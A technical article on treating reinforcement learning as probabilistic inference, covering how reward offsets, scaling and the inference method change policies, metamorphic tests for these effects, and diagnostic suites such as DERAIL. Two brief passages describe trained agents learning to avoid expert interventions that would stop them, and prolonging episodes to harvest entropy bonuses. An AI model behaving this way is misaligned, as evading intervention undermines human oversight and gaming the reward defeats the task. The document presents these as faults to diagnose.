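The answer from exact conditioning changes because conditioning also revises the agent's beliefs about when the process stops. Before conditioning, the process lasts two steps on average. Each further step lowers the total reward, so learning that every step was optimal suggests that the process stopped early. Under the first option, the average falls to 1.23 steps with the original rewards and to 1.07 after the subtraction. The first step, where the first option is better, therefore counts for more. With a very large subtraction, only the first step's rewards would matter, and the odds in favor of the first option would be e, or about 2.72.

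An analyst can restore the invariance by padding episodes to a fixed horizon and shifting the absorbing state's reward too, or by applying the discount to the rewards instead of the transitions. Discounting the rewards makes both options in this example deterministic, and exact conditioning then gives odds of 1.65 before and after the shift.

### What discounting the rewards changes

Discounting the rewards makes the agent's attitude to risk depend on time, so its best policy can change even when the task stays the same. A payoff t steps ahead enters the exponential at a scale of kγ^t, so the agent cares less about risk in later payoffs. Suppose an agent that maximizes exponential utility faces the earlier gamble again at every step, with γ = 0.9 and k = 1. It gambles on the first 13 steps. On the fourteenth, the scale falls to 0.254, below the 0.264 at which the gamble and the sure payoff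 tie, and the agent takes the sure payoff from then on.

Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, credit Jaquette with showing in 1976 that some optimal policy eventually stops changing. But how many steps that takes depends on task details the analyst usually doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues compute approximate solutions by storing a value for each state at the risk levels k, γk, γ²k and so on. The number of iterations grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

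Thoppe and colleagues study an alternative that Porteus proposed in 1975, which holds the risk level fixed in the recursion. In the notation for a risk-seeking agent, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/k) log E[exp(kγV(next state))]

An offset of c raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ), so this recursion keeps the offset invariance. It also has a best policy that doesn't change with time. However, it no longer maximizes the exponential utility of the discounted return. Thoppe and colleagues prove that, for risk-averse agents, it gives only a bound on that utility, and they show that the policy it selects can be worse than another time-independent one.

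For risk-neutral agents, a discount factor and a random chance of stopping lead to the same optimal policies. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that for exponential risk measures the two can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. When episodes really do stop at random, they recommend modelling the stopping explicitly and not discounting rewards. A time-independent policy can then be optimal, but the zero point of the reward matters again, because it determines how good stopping is compared with continuing.

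### The case for each method

Exact conditioning is ordinary Bayesian inference in the stated model, and it is the better method when "optimal" refers to a real event. If only reaching a goal matters, the likelihood is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and an action's weight is its probability of success. An action that succeeds 99 per cent of the time gets 1.98 times the weight of one that succeeds half the time. Fixed-dynamics inference cannot compare these two actions, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and any chance of failure therefore makes an action's expected return minus infinity.

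Optimism can also help an agent that is still learning, as in K-learning and Piray's exploration bonus. It makes sense when the agent is uncertain about something it could learn more about by trying, but it does not help with a gamble whose odds the agent already knows.

Fixed-dynamics inference keeps beliefs about chance realistic, but it does not produce the exact posterior. Levine concedes this is a little unsatisfying, because the answer no longer comes from simply conditioning the original model. Still, realistic beliefs usually matter more for an agent that has to act, since choosing a gamble does not improve its odds.

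The choice between them should depend on what the reward measures. If the return is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, it already includes the person's attitude to risk. With payoffs of 1, 3 and 0, this person prefers the sure option, and taking exponentials adds a preference for risk that the person doesn't have. If the return is an amount of money and the person has a risk-seeking exponential utility for money, exact conditioning ranks gambles correctly at one particular scale.

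### Making the attitude to risk a separate setting

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, connect the two methods through a single parameter, η. They keep the true dynamics, as fixed-dynamics inference does, but replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence of order 1 + η:

(1/η) log E_q[(q/p)^η]

Here p is the exact posterior over trajectories and q is the distribution that the policy produces under the true dynamics. When η is positive, the average depends most on trajectories that are much more common under q than under p. These are mostly trajectories in which the agent has bad luck, so minimizing the divergence makes it risk-averse. When η is negative, these trajectories matter less and the agent becomes risk-seeking.

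In terms of reward, the recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/η) log E[exp(−ηV(next state))]

with V and the policy as in fixed-dynamics inference. As η approaches zero, the second term becomes the ordinary average of V and the result is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. As η approaches −1, the policy approaches the exact posterior. For the gamble at a scale of 1, where the sure payoff has a value of 1, the intermediate cases are:

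| η | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (exact conditioning) | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 0 (fixed-dynamics inference) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Adding a constant to the whole return leaves the policy unchanged for every η. Rescaling the rewards does change the policy, but the analyst can now correct for the effect on risk by adjusting η. If all the rewards double, halving η keeps the certain equivalent of every gamble the same in the original units. Starting from η = −1, this raises the probability of gambling from 0.68 to 0.82, because the temperature has not changed and the choice is therefore less random. Leaving η at −1 and doubling the temperature along with the rewards restores the original policy.

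Ito and Kashima prove that η has no effect on the policy when the dynamics are deterministic. The randomness the agent adds to its own actions therefore doesn't count as a risk to avoid or seek.

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, extend the result to systems that change continuously, such as a vehicle disturbed by random forces. In their version, the attitude to risk is η divided by the temperature, so scale and risk remain linked when η is fixed. Their proof requires the noise and the controls to act on the system through the same channels. It also requires a specific control cost, which is higher where the noise is weaker and falls as η rises. A designer's existing cost for fuel or effort may not fit this requirement.

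Ito and Kashima tested the discrete version on a simulated pendulum. They trained policies on a pendulum of length 1, then tested them without retraining at lengths 1.25 and 1.5. The costs of the policy with η = 0.02 hardly changed, while the standard risk-neutral algorithm had a second cluster of high-cost episodes at length 1.5. This agrees with the theory that risk-averse control tolerates changes in the system, but they selected only one policy for each η. Training failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the updates contain exp(η × value) and become unstable. The usable range of η therefore depends on the scale of the costs, and in this test exact conditioning was far outside that range.

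When the discount is a chance of stopping, a nonzero η also makes the agent sensitive to reward offsets again, and risk aversion makes this worse. With γ = 0.5 and η = 1, a reward of −1 forever has a value of minus infinity, because the exponential of the accumulated penalty grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks. An option that gives −2 once and then −0.5 forever is worth −3.05, so the agent always takes it. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step makes both options worth minus infinity, and the agent can no longer rank them. Subtracting the maximum reward to keep exact conditioning well-behaved can therefore cause the same problem for a risk-averse agent.

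Risk aversion does not have to depend on scale. Su and colleagues use a measure called entropic value at risk, which starts from a chosen tail probability p between 0 and 1 and takes the highest value of

−(1/b) log E[exp(−b × return)] + (1/b) log p

over all positive risk levels b. If every reward doubles, the best b halves and the result doubles, so every comparison between policies stays the same. A whole-return constant simply adds to the result. The user specifies a probability, which has no units, and the risk level adjusts to the rewards.

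### Conditioning on success while ignoring later choices

Exact conditioning averages over both chance events and the agent's own later actions, which it assumes will follow the action prior. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, examine the consequences for models that learn from recorded behavior and generate a sequence one action at a time. To make such a model pursue a goal, the user conditions the next action on the goal being reached, at every step.

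Their example is a mountain race with two decisions. A runner first chooses a ridge or a forest. On the ridge, one path leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both paths give a success probability of 3/4. Under a uniform prior, half of the runners on the ridge take the right path, so conditioning on success gives the ridge a weight of 1/2 and the forest a weight of 3/4, and the runner picks the ridge only 40 per cent of the time. But a runner who reaches the ridge conditions on success again and always takes the right path, so the ridge's actual success probability is 1. If the runner accounted for this in the first choice, the weights would be 1 and 3/4, and the runner would pick the ridge 57 per cent of the time.

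Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. A more accurate predictive model would not remove it, because the prediction is already correct for a runner who chooses at random later. Fixed-dynamics inference does not remove it either. If the forest's 3/4 is treated as a reward of log(3/4), the whole race is deterministic and the runner picks the ridge 40 per cent of the time under both methods.

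Whether this is an error depends on what the prior represents. Taking the right path every time has a divergence of log 2 from a uniform prior, and this penalty lowers the ridge's weight from 1 to 1/2. If precise choices take effort for the runner, the low weight is correct. For a model that can condition again without penalty, the low weight undervalues any option that needs a good decision later.

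Retraining the model on its own actions reduces the mismatch. Each round's policy becomes the prior for the next, so the model learns what it will do on the ridge. The probability of choosing the ridge rises from 0.40 after one round to 0.47 after two, 0.54 after three and 0.90 after ten. Karwowski and Douglas prove that in deterministic environments this retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature. They tested the theory only in toy environments, so it is still unknown how much incoherence harms large models.

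When outcomes are random, retraining and lowering the temperature have different effects. Retraining averages each action's likelihoods and then raises the average to a power, while lowering the temperature raises the likelihoods to a power before averaging them. For the gamble at a scale of 0.1, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of the sure payoff by about 1.016, so the agent eventually always takes it. Lowering the temperature enough makes the agent gamble instead.

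Karwowski and Douglas also state that retraining never lowers the expected return and converges to an optimal policy if the first prior gives every action some probability. The gamble shows that this does not always hold in random environments. At a scale of 1, each round of retraining multiplies the gamble's odds by 2.12, so the agent converges on the option with the lower expected payoff. This happens because retraining maximizes the probability of "optimal", which is the expected value of exp(return).

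## Testing a conversion for changed behaviour

A conversion combines a likelihood, an offset, a scale and an inference method, and an analyst can rarely tell from the final policy which of them went wrong. The analyst can find out by computing or training the policy, changing one thing, and repeating the run. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a factorial program, whose answer for n + 1 must be (n + 1) times its answer for n. This kind of test can find errors without a known correct answer, which is useful here because nobody knows the right policy in advance.

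The five tests are:

- (a) add an offset to real steps only, meaning those before the episode ends;
- (b) add the same offset to absorbing steps too;
- (c) multiply every reward by a positive factor;
- (d) switch between fixed-dynamics inference and exact conditioning;
- (e) change the units of the actions, or duplicate an action.

An ordinary reward maximizer should serve as the control in all of these tests except (d). If its choice changes too, the problem lies in the altered reward. If only the inferred policy changes, the problem comes from reading reward as a log-likelihood.

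### A task with three options

An agent chooses once between three options with equal prior probability. Quitting takes one step and gives a reward of 2. The safe road takes three steps and gives 1 at each. The risky road also takes three steps and gives 5 on the last one with probability 1/2, and otherwise nothing. The expected returns are 2, 3 and 2.5, so an ordinary maximizer takes the safe road.

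The table shows the results at a temperature of one. The offset is −5 because the largest reward is 5. In test (e), the agent gets a second, identical quit button.

| Run | Quit | Safe road | Risky road | Average steps | Entropy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-dynamics inference | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.63 | 1.02 |
| (a) Offset on real steps only | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
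| (b) Offset on absorbing steps too | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.63 | 1.02 |
| (c) Rewards times 10 | 0.00005 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| (c) Rewards times 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 2.37 | 1.10 |
| (d) Exact conditioning | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 2.86 | 0.74 |
| (e) Second quit button | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.37 | 1.29 |

The ordinary maximizer quits in test (a) and takes the safe road in all the other runs.

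### The same offset in two places

If test (a) leaves every probability unchanged, the agent's choices probably don't affect how long an episode lasts. The analyst should try both positive and negative offsets. Adding 5 instead of subtracting it gives the safe road 0.62, the risky road 0.38 and quitting almost 0. The order is the same as before, so an analyst who checked only the order, and only with a positive offset, would miss the problem.

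The size of the change can also reveal whether something else changed. Here the offset is −5 and the safe road takes two more steps than quitting, so the log-odds of the safe road against quitting should fall by 10, and they do, from 1 to −9. If they fell by any other amount, something besides the offset would have changed, such as a temperature that adjusts itself.

In a trained agent, an offset can also change behaviour by affecting exploration. If a network's first estimates are near zero, a negative offset makes untried actions look better than tried ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested positive and negative offsets on an agent that tunes a search algorithm while it runs, with progress minus the computation used as the reward. Positive offsets failed completely on problems larger than 50. If a run ends when the search succeeds, a positive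 offset also rewards the agent for delay, so this result alone can't show whether the failure came from exploration or from the incentive to delay.

When (a) changes the policy and (b) doesn't, the cause is the way episodes end. In a discounted task, test (b) needs a value for the absorbing state. For an offset of c, this value is c/(1 − γ), so an offset of −5 with γ = 0.99 gives −500. *LS-IQ* (2023) uses this formula in imitation learning and shows that it gives the same Q-values as learning the absorbing state's value step by step. Most programs use zero instead, whatever the sign of the rewards. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes setting the value too low on purpose, which suits tasks where an ending means failure but would discourage an agent from reaching a goal.

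The result of test (b) can change even when the objective hasn't. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks that never end. In such tasks, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They trained four standard algorithms on each task, and performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations. In many of them, the agent ended up worse than a random policy. With γ = 0.99, the offset adds 10,000 to every value, and small errors in estimating that number hide the differences between states.

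Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed this sensitivity to shifts in reward. If the policy recovers with that correction, the network had failed to learn. But the correction is only safe in tasks that never end, because in other tasks it adds its own offset to the reward on real steps. Solving a small version of the task exactly is a more reliable check.

The analyst should also test how the program marks the end of an episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop the agent, which ended the episode. Even with the added reward fixed at zero, the agent learned to avoid interventions regardless of the effect on its task, and its success rate collapsed, because stopping cut off every later reward. The remedy was to treat each intervention as a truncation, which ends the episode but still has the critic count the value of the next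 state. Programs should treat time limits the same way if the agent can't observe how much time is left.

Wan and colleagues show how much the treatment of falls in training can affect behaviour. They trained soft actor-critic on a simulated humanoid in two ways. In the first, only the rewards before a fall counted. In the second, a fall carried a penalty of 10 and returned the robot to its starting position, and later rewards still counted. In a test of 10,000 steps, the robot trained the second way needed about 164 resets and received a reward of 8.0 per step, while the other needed 1.4 resets and received 6.2 per step.

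### A different scale

At a fixed temperature, test (c) should change the probabilities. If it doesn't, some part of the program is probably adjusting the temperature or normalizing the returns. To confirm that scale is the only cause of the change, the analyst can multiply the temperature by the same factor as the rewards, which should restore the original policy. A change in which option ranks first is more serious than a change in probabilities because it violates even the weaker standard.

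If adjusting the temperature doesn't restore the policy, the learning process may be at fault. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) provide a ready-made test for this in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. Their suite, bsuite, repeats five basic tasks with rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, using four random seeds for each factor. They ran it on a deep Q-network, which is an ordinary reward maximizer. Plain gradient descent did particularly badly on the scale tests, and two optimizers that adapt their step sizes did better. That difference comes entirely from learning, because the optimal policy of an ordinary reward maximizer can't depend on scale.

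### The other inference method

If test (d) changes nothing, chance may not matter to the choice, or the scale may be too small to reveal the difference. With rewards multiplied by 0.1, exact conditioning still favours the safe road over the risky one, at 0.35 against 0.34. It starts to favour the risky road at a factor of about 0.16. The test therefore has to use the scale at which the agent will run.

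In a trained agent, another possible reason is how the critic computes its targets. Exact conditioning requires averaging exp(V) over next states and then taking the logarithm. A critic that sees one next state at a time computes log(exp(V)), which is just V. Averaging these targets during training then gives fixed-dynamics inference, even if the program's documentation calls it something else.

If the two methods disagree, the analyst should compare them with the ordinary maximizer. Here exact conditioning favors a road with a lower expected return, so it has made the agent risk-seeking, which is an error if the reward was already a utility.

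### New units and extra buttons

Test (e) should duplicate actions in two places. Duplicating an option at the choice itself gives it more weight under an entropy bonus, and also under a divergence penalty if the prior is uniform over buttons. With three quit buttons, quitting becomes the most likely option, at 0.41. Dividing quitting's original prior probability among its buttons restores the probabilities in the first row of the table.

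Duplicating actions later in an episode distinguishes an entropy bonus from a divergence penalty. With two identical buttons at each of the safe road's last two steps, the entropy bonus raises that road's probability from 0.51 to 0.80, while the divergence penalty leaves it unchanged.

A change of units also distinguishes an entropy bonus from a penalty for diverging from a uniform distribution. Suppose every step now requires a steering setting that affects nothing. With the entropy bonus, recording that setting on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 lowers the probability of quitting from 0.19 to 0.002. The same change has no effect under the penalty, provided the uniform distribution covers the new range.

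Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind in a four-room maze. The agent started at the bottom right and earned a reward only at a goal in the top left. They repeated the action "right" n times in the list of actions, so with 35 copies a uniform policy moves right 92 per cent of the time and left less than 3 per cent. As n grew, soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start.

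Their alternative rewards randomness in the next state instead of in the action. When the dynamics are deterministic, this treats actions that lead to the same state as one action, and their agent reached the goal. On standard simulated robots, the change helped mostly when rewards were sparse, so test (e) is more likely to reveal a problem in a task with sparse rewards.

### Symptoms in training curves

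The table describes the usual pattern for each fault, though other bugs can produce similar curves.

| Episode length | Value estimates | Entropy | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to the minimum | Settle near the return for ending at once | Falls | Negative offset on real steps only | (a) changes the policy, (b) does not |
| Rises to the time limit | Climb while the task's own return stalls | Stays high | Positive offset, often an entropy bonus | (a), or (e) with new units |
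| Unchanged | Move by a constant | Unchanged | Harmless offset | (b) |
| Varies | Move by a large constant while performance drops | Varies | Failure to learn large values | (b) in a task that never ends |
| Settles early | Follow one option | Falls early to near zero | Scale too large | (c) |
| Like that of a random policy | Consist mostly of the entropy bonus | Stays near its maximum | Scale too small | (c) |
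| Varies | Too high for gambles but not for certain outcomes | Varies | Exact conditioning | (d) |
| Varies | Rise with the number of copies | Rises with the number of copies | Duplicated actions | (e) |

Value estimates alone are a poor guide to whether behaviour has changed. In the three-option task, the harmless offset in test (b) lowers the value of the starting state by 15, while the harmful one in test (a) lowers it by only 6.7. In the never-ending version of their chain task, Yu, Zhang and Xu found that soft actor-critic's value estimates fluctuated even though the agent spent 47 of 50 steps at the rewarding end, the most possible. Exact conditioning gives the safe road its correct value of 3 but gives the risky road a value of 4.3, although the risky road's average reward is 2.5.

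Entropy can be ambiguous too. It falls almost to zero both in test (a) and when rewards are ten times as large, but the average episode lasts one step in test (a) and three with the larger rewards. The analyst should also record the task's original return, without the offset or the entropy bonus.

Automatic debugging tools monitor some of the same curves. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents one that correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults in programs from a question-and-answer site. It warns when episodes keep reaching the step limit while the reward stays low, and lists a limit that is too low as a common cause. If the agent is prolonging episodes to collect entropy bonuses, raising the limit would only give it more time to do so. The tool also flags unnormalized rewards, but under the likelihood reading,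 normalizing them changes the policy unless the temperature changes too.

### DERAIL's paired tasks

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn a reward or a policy from human data. Two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for a bias towards long or short episodes. Each has three states. From the first, every action leads to the second. From the second, the agent can return to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. All rewards are +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep moving between the first two states, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

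Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds. They tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method that uses a discriminator. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. Since all three were nominally the same algorithm, the difference came from details of the code, such as the sign of the discriminator's reward.

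One method learns from preferences between pairs of behavior segments. Its performance ranged from random to expert on both tasks. The implementation compared segments of equal length, which all had the same total reward here, so the method learned nothing and kept whatever reward its random initialization had produced.

A good score on only one of the pair doesn't show that an agent has learned anything. An agent that always stays as long as possible gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+, and one that always leaves gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm−. To pass both, an agent has to behave differently depending on the sign of the reward. A method that picked a sign at random each time would still pass both in a quarter of attempts, so the test needs several seeds.

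The pair also shows a problem with the standard conversion. Subtracting the maximum reward from the real steps turns both tasks into the same task, with zero reward everywhere, so no agent can pass both. Even without that subtraction, an entropy bonus can make an agent fail EarlyTerm−. Because the first state has two identical actions, the bonus adds log 2 times the temperature to each loop, which exceeds the loop's penalty of 2 when the temperature is above about 2.9.

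An agent can pass both tasks and still have a termination bias, because each task has only one way to end an episode early. Detecting an agent that values success and failure equally requires tasks with several endings, like those used by Jena and colleagues.

Another DERAIL task, RiskyPath, corresponds to test (d). The agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1 per step, or a shortcut that arrives one step sooner half the time and otherwise leads to a state with a reward of −100. Under exact conditioning at a temperature of one, the shortcut gets e/2, or about 1.36, times the weight of the safe path, because the exponential of the loss is practically zero. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that trajectories are likely in proportion to the exponential of their return, did poorly on this task. A later version that accounts for the true dynamics did well.

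### Fixed-length episodes and newer suites

The developers of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, recommend testing only on episodes of fixed length. By default, the library raises an error if someone trains GAIL, a related adversarial method or the preference-based method on episodes of variable length. The developers explain that an agent can solve Cart Pole or Mountain Car by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Learning a value for the absorbing state removes the bias, but every algorithm can still exploit the information in how an episode ends. The developers allow exceptions, for example when the ending condition is trivial, such as a robot falling over, and the behavior to learn is complex.

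Fixed-length episodes remove the difference between tests (a) and (b), because no episode has absorbing steps before the horizon. This makes them a good setting for tests (c) to (e). But a conversion that passes with fixed-length episodes may still fail when episodes can end early, so the analyst has to run test (a) on the task the agent will face.

None of bsuite's experiments adds a constant to the reward or changes what follows the end of an episode. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a newer suite, points out that DERAIL tests different features in different environments. It also notes that making a standard benchmark harder often changes several kinds of difficulty at once, so a failure doesn't reveal its cause. The three-option task avoids this problem because each test changes only one thing about the task.
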